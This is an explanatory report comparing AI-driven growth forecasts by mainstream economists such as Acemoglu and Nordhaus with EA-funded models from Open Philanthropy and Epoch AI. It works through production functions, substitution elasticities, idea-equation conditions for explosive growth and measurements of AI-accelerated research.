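# AI growth and timeline models from mainstream economists and academics, compared with those of effective-altruist origin

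## What growth forecasts and AI timelines measure, and who produced them

Economists, AI researchers and charitable foundations have produced very different estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic output, and how soon. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that it will raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) examines models in which world output grows by more than 30% a year. He judges such growth before 2100 "plausible but far from certain". World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years (Davidson, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, 2021, a shorter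 companion piece) and grow almost fourteenfold in ten years.

At least part of this gap arises because the two figures measure different things, and a person could accept both without contradiction. Acemoglu's figure is the total gain over one decade, in productivity alone, from a particular set of AI uses. Davidson's is an annual growth rate for world output that might occur at some point this century if AI could do most of what workers do.

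### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year, and growth figures usually exclude inflation. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

A production function is an equation that turns inputs into output. The common textbook form is

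Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and A stands for everything that lets the same capital and labour yield more. The growth of A is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Nobody observes it directly: statisticians subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output growth and keep the remainder. Suppose α is 0.35, capital grows by 3% and labour by 1%. Together they supply 1.05 + 0.65 = 1.7 points of growth, so if output grew by 3%, TFP accounts for the other 1.3.

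In competitive markets α is also the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. The research institute Epoch AI sets it at 0.35 by default in its simulation model, *GATE* (2025), and lets users choose anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Because α is below one, capital alone has diminishing returns. At 0.35, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only about 27%, whereas doubling both doubles output. Much of the argument about AI and growth comes from the fact that investment can multiply machines but not people. If machines could do the work of people, investment could multiply both inputs at once.

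A technology also raises GDP and total factor productivity (TFP) by different amounts. MIT reports that Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, which is higher than his TFP estimate because firms that find new uses for machines also buy more of them.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another as their relative prices change. Take an economy of many equally important tasks, and let AI make a third of them a hundred times more productive while the rest stay as they were. With the standard constant-elasticity function, output rises to (⅓ × 100^ρ + ⅔)^(1/ρ) times its old level, where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity. (At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula reduces to 100^⅓.)

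| Elasticity between tasks | Output after a hundredfold improvement | Output if the improvement has no limit | Income share of the improved tasks (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | no ceiling | 83% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | no ceiling | 33% |
| ⅔ | 2.04 times | 2.25 times | 5% |

When the elasticity is above one, the economy can shift toward whatever has become cheap. When it is below one, people need the tasks in combination, so the two thirds that AI doesn't improve keep output below 2.25 times its starting level, even if AI does an infinite amount of the other third. GATE's documentation uses the same figure to explain its own parameter. The last column shows that when the elasticity is low, the tasks AI transforms become a trivial part of the economy by value.

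The economist William Baumol described the wider pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises fast in some industries and hardly at all in others, wages rise in both, because both hire from the same pool of workers. Nursing and live music therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and because people keep buying them, they take up a growing share of spending. The growth rate of the whole economy then moves towards that of the slowly improving industries.

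The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is different from the elasticity between tasks. Davidson's case for explosive growth needs capital that substitutes very well for labour. GATE keeps the elasticity between tasks below one (the default is about 0.6), but the model can still produce accelerating growth because a "digital worker" replaces the person within an automated task. A low elasticity between tasks therefore does not by itself rule out very fast growth, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether any tasks remain that AI cannot do.

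### Capability, spread and growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of what AI systems will be able to do and how far they will spread. This involves three separate questions: when AI will reach a given capability, how fast firms, households and governments will adopt it, and how much growth will follow from a given amount of use. AI might be able to do most office work by 2030 while employers take another thirty years to reorganise around it. Or employers might adopt it at once and output might rise only modestly, for the reasons Baumol gave.

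AI timelines often forecast economic effects as well as AI capability. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in her 2020 forecast as AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20% to 30% a year. Her dates therefore depend on how quickly AI spreads and how much growth it causes, as well as on what it can do. A reader who expects capable AI soon but slow adoption would give a later date on her definition than on one based on test performance. Because dates like Cotra's imply such rapid growth, Davidson turned to growth economics to find out whether economic forecasting gave strong grounds for dismissing them, and concluded that it did not. His own work mainly examines what growth models predict if AI substitutes very effectively for human labour in production and research.

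GATE models the whole chain. Investment buys computing power and research, which determine what tasks AI can do and how cheaply. Automating those tasks raises output, and part of the output is reinvested. GATE covers the spread of AI in less detail. It includes the costs of expanding capital quickly, but a single benevolent planner makes the investment decisions, which leaves little room for managers who hesitate or regulators who refuse.

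Acemoglu takes existing estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each, and calculates their combined effect on the economy. His total estimates growth for a stated amount of AI use, so we can infer little from it about what more capable systems would do. The weak-link models of Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and the models that followed them, also address growth, but they start from a path of automation and calculate how far slowly improving tasks hold output back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", focus mostly on how AI spreads.

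Two further approaches start from economic evidence rather than from AI. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looks for signs in economic statistics that information technology is about to set off ever-accelerating growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, *Tracking the economic singularity*, builds on his tests. Neither forecasts when AI will acquire any particular ability, and both could show no acceleration during rapid technical progress that has not yet reached the national accounts.

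Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use long-term interest rates instead. They argue that if investors expected transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, whether it brought riches or extinction, they would save less and rates would be high. Their argument depends on consumption, or survival, over the life of the bond. Low rates could therefore mean that investors expect weak AI, capable AI that spreads slowly, or widely used AI that adds little growth, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

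The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to separating the questions, but it divides them differently, into AI progress, economic effects and the best policy response. Respondents see three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the fastest, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capabilities and not adoption, which regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could delay. Respondents then forecast GDP growth and other variables under each scenario. Each scenario fixes capability, but the growth forecast combines how widely AI is adopted with how much that adoption affects growth. An economist who forecasts low growth under the fastest scenario may doubt that firms will adopt the technology, or that adoption will have much effect.

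### Who built and paid for the models

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and some of its members prioritise the long-run effects of AI. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes Open Philanthropy as a leading funder of the movement's causes. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This report calls a model "EA-origin" if it was built at such an organisation or with its money, and the label is not a judgement of the model's quality.

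| Work | Authors' institutions | Funder | Quantity forecast or measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Date when AI drives world output growth of about 20–30% a year |
| Davidson | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Plausibility of world output growth above 30% a year by 2100 |
| *GATE* | Epoch AI | Donors to Epoch AI, including Coefficient Giving | Paths of automation, investment and world output under chosen assumptions |
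| Acemoglu | MIT | No EA grant known | TFP and GDP gain over ten years |
| Nordhaus | Yale | No EA grant known | Signs of accelerating growth in economic data |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Stanford | No EA grant known | Twelve indicators of economic transformation |
| Chow and colleagues | Halperin: University of Virginia (2026) | No EA grant known | Market expectations over 30 to 50 years |
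| Karger and colleagues | Chicago Fed, Forecasting Research Institute, six universities | Open Philanthropy | US GDP and TFP growth, labour-force participation and wealth inequality, 2030 and 2050 |

The absence of a known grant is weaker evidence than a declared grant. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists general support from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Both grants came after GATE, so they show who funds the institute but not who paid for that paper. However, Open Philanthropy had supported earlier work on explosive growth by Epoch researchers.

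The two sides overlap in who funds and publishes their work. Open Philanthropy funded the survey of mainstream economists' forecasts, and most of those economists still expect growth fairly close to historical rates. The interest-rate argument, which many people cite as an economist's case against short timelines, appeared as a post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. By November 2023 the post carried a note saying it was now an academic paper.

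The two communities share some people and have read each other's work. Philip Trammell is on the small research team behind Stanford's dashboard and is also an economist at Epoch AI, according to Forethought's *Philip Trammell*. He co-authored the 2026 survey and reviewed a draft of Davidson's report. Basil Halperin co-authored the survey too, and wrote the interest-rate post. Davidson thanks Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones for comments, and GATE's acknowledgements include Charles Jones, Tyler Cowen and Anton Korinek, all academic economists. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study government at Georgetown, list Davidson among the macroeconomists.

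### What counts as method and what as prior

If the two sides know each other's work, they may still disagree because they use different methods. Methods differ when models have different structures (their equations, and which quantities they explain rather than assume), include different causal channels, or use different kinds of evidence. For example, two models differ in method if only one lets AI speed up research, so that better technology yields still better technology, or if one uses evidence from task-level experiments and the other from bond prices.

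The other possibility is that they hold different priors, meaning different beliefs about AI or growth before they run any model. Priors affect the inputs, the scenarios researchers think worth modelling, and the period of history they use for comparison. Davidson illustrates the choice of period. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years, while world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. He calls the forecasts based on these records the "standard story" and the "explosive growth story", and adds an "ignorance story" for someone who does not trust either enough to rule the other out. Researchers mostly decide which record deserves more weight before they write any equations.

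Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's transformative potential are fundamentally about history and technological change, not about the technology itself. They base this on a close reading of what the two camps have written, which can show that the camps hold differing beliefs about these subjects but not how much of any numerical gap those beliefs explain. Karger and colleagues do divide disagreement statistically, but they divide it between beliefs about AI progress and beliefs about its economic effects, and either kind of belief could come from a method or a prior.

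In practice the two categories overlap. Fisher and Severini describe a long dispute between the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential technological progress, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who fits S-shaped curves that flatten out. They classify it as a dispute over model specification, but Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off, which would make it a dispute over an input. Modis once fitted an S-curve to early internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%; in the United States it is now about 92%. An S-curve was a reasonable choice, since a percentage can't rise indefinitely, but his estimate of the ceiling was too low.

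The same ambiguity affects the growth models. In GATE, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is an input that users can change, but the model's structure restricts it to values below one. Acemoglu's ten-year horizon seems a modest choice of method, but it also excludes any effects of AI on research that take longer to appear. Fisher and Severini connect the horizon to his scepticism about forecasting such effects at all.

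The most practical way to test whether two forecasts disagree because of their priors or their methods is to run one side's equations with the other side's inputs. The disagreement was mainly about priors if the result moves most of the way to the other side's forecast, and about method if it stays roughly where it was. But some inputs can't be swapped without changing the model. A model of cost savings on existing tasks, for example, has no variable for AI speeding up research.

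## The growth models of Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI

The EA-origin growth models include a variable for AI speeding up research, and most are built around it. The forecast that prompted them, however, contains very little economics. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using biological quantities such as the processing power of the human brain as reference points, or "anchors". She then projected how soon falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would put that much computation within a developer's reach, which gave her a probability for each date. Davidson reports her figures as roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Cotra estimated when the system would arrive but assumed its effect on growth, which Davidson set out to examine.

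### Workers that investment can produce

Davidson bases his case for growth above 30% a year on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that an economy can make more of them by spending its own output. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can build more of them. Labour was too while food was scarce, since more output could feed more people, but this stopped being true in developed countries from about 1880, when families had fewer children as they grew richer.

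Suppose Google announces tomorrow that it has AI robots able to do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. (Davidson offers this as a deliberately extreme fiction.) The loop then runs as follows:

1. Firms spend part of their output on more robots, so the workforce grows with investment.
2. Machines stop running short of people to operate them, so capital no longer runs into diminishing returns.
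3. Some of the robots do research. Any number of factories can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its machines, its workers and its stock of ideas more than doubles its output.
4. The larger output pays for still more robots, in factories and in laboratories.

Replacing workers in production can raise growth a good deal by itself. Adding research is what lets growth keep accelerating.

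In many of the models Davidson examined, growth becomes explosive if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one, even if robots are imperfect substitutes for workers. The requirement is still demanding, since by his summary AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technologies. Automating a fixed set of tasks and then stopping would boost growth only temporarily.

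### The idea equation

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends partly on how hard new ideas are to find. Charles Jones proposed the usual equation in 1995, and his framework goes by the name of semi-endogenous growth theory. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), writes it as

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the amount added to it per year, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because people find the easier ideas first.

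Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises. To hold it steady, research effort has to keep growing, and technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes λ/β to be about 0.32 for the US economy, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year for productivity to grow by 1% a year.

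The equation therefore implies slower growth in a world without advanced AI. Population growth is slowing, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and technology with it. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to semi-endogenous models being the explanation of recent growth, and he finds stagnation this century highly plausible for the same reason.

Now let output pay for research as well as production. Write output as Y = A × K^b, where K stands for everything that investment can produce, including AI workers, and b measures how strongly output responds to it. Suppose K and spending on research both grow at some steady rate g. Technology then grows at (λ/β) × g, and output grows at (b + λ/β) × g. If the sum in brackets exceeds one, output grows faster than the inputs it pays for, so next year's investment can grow faster still. The condition for accelerating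 growth is

b + λ/β > 1

When people do the work, b is roughly the capital share, 0.35, so the sum is 0.67 and growth fades unless the population keeps rising. If AI workers can replace people throughout the economy, b rises to about one and the sum to 1.32. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that any b above 0.68 puts the sum above one, so the conclusion holds even with a fair amount of diminishing returns in production.

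In these calculations, the result depends mainly on b. When b is one, any positive value of λ/β produces acceleration, however quickly ideas get harder to find. But nobody has measured b for an economy run by AI workers. Its value follows from the assumption that AI can do nearly all the work, and a sceptic who accepts that assumption has already conceded most of the conclusion.

The condition also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. Growth could accelerate for a long time without reaching 30%. Nor does acceleration have to lead to infinite output in a finite time, an implication that makes some economists distrust these models. Davidson answers that every model applies only within limits, and that some models of explosive growth never reach infinity. Ord, who writes about AI capabilities rather than GDP, argues more precisely that improvement can be faster than exponential but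 can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time taken by each lap of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. He attributes the frequent prediction of a singularity partly to the use of a power of A in the equation for convenience. If Ȧ equals A × log A instead, growth is doubly exponential and always finite.

### Davidson's probabilities and an economist's objections

Davidson assigns more than 10% to explosive growth this century. He multiplies a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance above one third that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the same report he gives about 30% for explosive growth by 2100, which is consistent because the 10% is a minimum. (Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, a condition that Davidson doesn't attach to it.)

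The first of his two inputs is an AI timeline, and his sources for it disagree widely. He cites probabilities of human-level AI by 2080 of about 70% from Cotra and about 15% from his own earlier study of comparable technological projects. A survey of AI practitioners gave about 30% or 60% for full automation by that year, depending on how the question was asked. Multiplying these figures by one third gives a range of 5% to 23%. The one third is his own judgement. He thinks some bottleneck, such as regulation or slow physical experiments, is less likely than not to prevent 30% growth, and says he has spent "very little time" on the question.

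Davidson also cites a survey of experts on long-run growth, all of whom thought it 90% likely that growth of GDP per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. He gives the survey limited weight because the organisers showed the experts growth data for the twentieth century, didn't mention AI and asked nothing about unlikely outcomes. His reservations are fair, but the survey still shows what economists expected when nobody prompted them to consider AI.

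Benjamin Jones, one of the economists behind the weak-link models, reviewed the report. He praised its balance and its account of feedback loops. He thought 30% growth very unlikely but declined to give a probability.

Jones first objected to Davidson's use of precedent. Davidson had argued that world growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise is not unthinkable. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows well. If growth started at 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and if it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. The record does firmly show that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded that this made him less inclined to rely on the argument. He added that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss the 3% growth that eventually came, and he proposed counting only growth rates that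 societies had sustained through several doublings of output. The precedent is still a reason not to dismiss 30% growth without examining the case for it, but it doesn't make such growth likely, and Davidson didn't claim that it does.

Jones then asked what 30% growth would involve. Incomes that double every two and a half years rise about a thousandfold in 25 years, whereas income per person in the United States today is only about a hundred times the level needed to avoid starvation. Davidson answered that some people already consume over $1 million of goods and services a year, while the world average income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to their level would take a hundredfold increase, which 18 years of 30% growth would achieve without any new kind of infrastructure. The reply works best for things that AI could copy cheaply, but rich people also buy land in desirable places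 and other people's time, which AI can't multiply so easily.

Jones also expected political resistance. New technologies arriving at that pace would make existing equipment and skills worthless, he argued, and their owners would try to block the change, as they do at ordinary rates of growth. Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work in medicine, law or teaching while qualified humans gave legal approval, and that places with looser rules would prosper and others would copy them. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question.

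Jones put most weight on bottlenecks of the kind Baumol described, and he found them in research too. For example, an AI scientist that needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories has to wait for one. In the idea equation, more researchers always produce more ideas, and there is no term for such delays.

### What an AI worker would cost

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed the arguments again two years later, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They count growth as explosive when world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster does not qualify.

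Besides the argument from ideas, they examine an economy with no technological progress at all, which invests only in machines and AI workers. Output grows at a steady rate that depends on the share of output saved, s, and on c, the cost of the computing hardware and electricity for one AI that does as much work as one person. Using US figures for capital, the labour force and labour's share of income, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

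c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate c, they start from a best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. When they wrote, a dollar's worth of hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so an AI worker as efficient as the brain would cost about $15,000. The condition then holds if the economy saves 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. A delay of a few years between investing and getting the new workers lowers growth only slightly.

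The estimate of the brain's computing power matters enormously here, as putting other costs into their formula shows:

| Cost of one AI worker | Savings rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $30,000 | 32% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

If AI needs ten times as much computation as the estimate assumes, explosive growth by this route would require the economy to save everything it produces, which rules it out. Cheaper hardware would make it possible again, but the two authors conservatively assume that hardware prices stay constant. The predicted growth rate therefore depends on the same biological anchor as Cotra's forecast dates.

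Finally, they argue that if AI automates most work within a short period, output may jump to a much higher level even if growth later falls back. A tenfold rise over eight years, for example, would mean average growth of 33% a year.

They consider nine objections to these arguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, failure to make AI do what people intend, and a preference for goods made by humans. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only with lasting coordination between countries. They complain that many of the other objections come without an estimate of how much growth the supposed limit would still allow. They also acknowledge rival accounts of economic history, including one by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, that treat institutions as more fundamental than the number of people producing ideas. Someone who accepts such an account should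 be less confident that a larger workforce of any kind would bring explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu see about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against much confidence in that estimate. Because it covers both events, the chance they give to explosive growth if automation happens must be at least as high. Davidson put the corresponding chance above one third. He and they rely on largely the same growth theory, so the difference seems to come mainly from how they judge the obstacles and the chance of automation.

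### GATE

Both of these works ask what would happen if AI workers existed. *GATE* also calculates when they appear, using three linked modules.

The AI development module turns spending into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that run on it. The money goes into chips, factories and data centres, and into hardware and software research that makes each later dollar buy more. The automation module uses the computing power spent on training AI to determine what share of work tasks AI can do, and the computing power available for running it to determine how many "digital workers" can do those tasks. Epoch AI credits the idea behind this step partly to Cotra. The macroeconomic module then combines human and digital labour with capital to produce output.

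Users choose the inputs, including the amount of computation needed for full automation, the returns to research and the physical limits of hardware. They also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force permanently. The model then produces year-by-year paths for output, consumption, investment, computing power and automation. Epoch AI built it to explore scenarios, so a run on the default settings shows what follows from those settings, without estimating how likely it is.

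Two features of GATE respond to objections like those Jones raised. The first is adjustment costs, the extra expense of building up capital quickly. These costs do not cap output, but they lead the model's planner to spread investment over more years, so automation and growth arrive later and less abruptly.

The second is a factor of production that investment can't increase, such as land or natural resources. It lowers b in the earlier condition. If land and resources earned a tenth of all income in a simple production function, b would be 0.9 after full automation, and doubling everything else would raise output by 87%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the growth of ideas would more than make up the difference, since 0.9 + 0.32 exceeds one. GATE, however, leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, and its hardware eventually approaches physical limits, so the fixed factor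 can slow growth once AI has automated the available tasks.

That omission makes GATE more cautious than it might be, but other simplifications make it less cautious. The model ignores shortages of training data and treats the list of tasks as fixed, although new kinds of work may appear as AI takes over old ones. In its basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much computation automation will require. Epoch AI offers an optional setting in which investors are uncertain about this and learn as they go, which it expects to slow investment and automation. The timing still depends heavily on the computation needed for full automation, as it did for Cotra.

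### Measuring the feedback inside AI research

By 2026, AI was doing enough work in AI laboratories for researchers to try measuring part of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power, which it calls "self-sustaining acceleration". Nine economists, including Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, wrote the paper. Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, led the work, and METR supported it financially.

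This loop is narrower than Davidson's because output doesn't fund any additional research. The condition therefore no longer includes b, and all the additional research has to come from better algorithms. In the simplest case, which Ord describes, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the research workforce. Substituting this into the idea equation raises A to the power 1 + λ − β, and progress accelerates only if λ/β is greater than one. The value of 0.32 for the whole US economy would fall well short.

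Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI does all the research. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed one:

- the return to research, which is λ/β for AI algorithms;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI;
- the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms.

They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, or raise it by about 15% per point.

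The observed gain appears to be smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, the evidence on whether AI helped engineers was inconclusive. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

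The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it is self-reported and engineers' labour is only one input to research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

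The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list several figures for how fast algorithms improve, and putting each into their formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives quite different requirements:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
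| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate of progress, a productivity gain of 9% per point would make the feedback strong enough. That combination is doubtful, because it pairs the highest progress estimate with a productivity figure that is probably inflated. Even so, the finding that feedback is too weak depends on a quantity that researchers haven't estimated precisely.

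*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks (efficiency). Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, which in the model means a return above one for each. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, and occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and for experiments, either of which could make acceleration harder.

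In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They regard the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

The result also doesn't cover the loop at the centre of Davidson's report, in which AI can raise revenue or output, which then pays for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop but leave it out of their calculation because it is larger and slower. Including it would make acceleration easier. But the loop might also run into limits, since spending on AI can't outgrow the economy indefinitely and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

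Acceleration inside the labs would not necessarily show up in GDP either. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, and at other work that computers can check automatically, while remaining much less useful in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Davidson's 30% growth requires broad acceleration, with AI doing most of the work people now do for a living.

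## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If AI began to do most of the work that people now do for a living, economic statistics should show it well before growth reached 30% a year. Nordhaus worked out what the signs would be and looked for them in US data. He circulated a first draft in September 2015 and a revision in January 2017, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the article in 2021. The equations and figures below come from the 2017 draft, which uses data up to 2014 or 2015. The published article keeps the draft's conclusion that "the Singularity is not near". Its introduction, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls that conclusion tentative and adds that the tests can give early warning.

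Nordhaus complains that the computer scientists' case for a singularity contains no economics. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but this does not necessarily affect total output, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People can't eat information, and making almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computing therefore depends on how easily it can replace these other inputs.

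### A model with two inputs

The model has only two inputs. One is labour, which also stands in for everything else that grows slowly. The other is "information capital", meaning computers, software and whatever improves as fast as they do. Output is

Y = F(A × K, L)

where K is the stock of information capital, A is its productivity and L is labour. Labour grows at a steady rate n and A at a steady rate h. Nothing else improves, so technical change makes capital more productive but never workers. The economy saves a fixed share s of its output and turns it into more capital, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year.

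The growth rate of output, g(Y), is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs:

g(Y) = α × [h + g(K)] + (1 − α) × n

Here α is capital's share of income, and the term in square brackets is the growth of effective capital, A × K. When computers improve quickly, effective capital grows much faster than labour. The long-run result then depends on whether α rises or falls, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

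If the elasticity is below one, α falls towards zero. Output growth falls to n, so output per person stops growing, however fast computers improve.

If the elasticity is exactly one, the capital share α stays constant, and capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, n + h × α/(1 − α). With a capital share of 35% and capital improving by 10% a year, output per person would grow by 5.4% a year. That is more than double the usual rate, but growth doesn't accelerate.

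If the elasticity is above one, α rises towards one and labour drops out of the equation. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = c × A × K, where c is a constant, and its growth rate becomes

g(Y) = h + s × c × A − δ

The growth rate keeps rising because A keeps growing. Nordhaus calls this result surprising and ran a numerical simulation partly to check that it wasn't a mistake.

Growth accelerates in this model even though technology, A, improves at a constant pace however much the economy spends on research. The model therefore lacks the idea feedback central to Davidson's case. The acceleration comes from capital, which both produces output and is made from it, and which gradually takes over production. Nordhaus also considers models in which output funds new ideas, but sets them aside because productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years and because unbounded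 growth in those models requires research to have no diminishing returns. Neither Davidson nor Erdil and Besiroglu need that assumption, because AI workers in their models already remove most of the diminishing returns in production.

The word "singularity" is a little misleading for this model because output never becomes infinite. It follows the doubly exponential path that Ord describes, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Nordhaus therefore needs an arbitrary threshold, growth of 20% a year, to say when a singularity has begun.

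### Why consumers cannot cause a singularity on their own

People could also shift their spending towards information, without any change in how firms produce things. Nordhaus analyses an economy that makes two goods, information and handicrafts, from the same input. Suppose productivity rises by 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Total consumption then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of spending on each good.

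If the elasticity of demand between the two goods is below one, the result is Baumol's cost disease. If it is above one, spending shifts towards information and growth rises, which he calls "Baumol's cost euphoria". But overall growth is an average of the two goods' growth rates, so in this example it levels off at the faster rate, 10%. Unlike information capital, the information that consumers buy doesn't help produce more information.

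The shift can also be extremely slow. Computers made up about 2% of consumption in 2000, and their prices fell by about 10% a year relative to other goods over the following decade. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would have grown to 2.6% after ten years, and Nordhaus reports almost exactly that increase. If the same formula held indefinitely, computers would reach half of consumer spending after about 155 years.

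He then tested for the effect in US data on 89 categories of consumption going back to 1929. On the whole, the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending. This slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But six categories of information goods and services, including internet access and telecommunications, gained share in every period, though he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

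### The simulation

In his simulation, Nordhaus holds labour constant, lets capital's productivity improve by 10% a year and sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years, and his chart ends at 200% a year. Once capital dominates production, the growth rate itself rises by about 10% a year, so it takes about 25 years to go from 20% to 200%. Growth therefore passes the 20% threshold somewhere around year 50. According to Nordhaus, this happens at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and he uses that 80% share as a benchmark in two of his tests.

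The long wait comes mainly from the elasticity. With a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to

(A × K / L)^(1 − 1/σ)

and at 1.25 the exponent is only 0.2. For capital's share to rise from 35% to 80%, this ratio has to increase 7.4 times, which means effective capital per worker has to increase about 22,600 times. With an elasticity of 2, an increase of 55 times would be enough. A singularity can thus be generations away or fairly close depending on a number that economists have trouble measuring.

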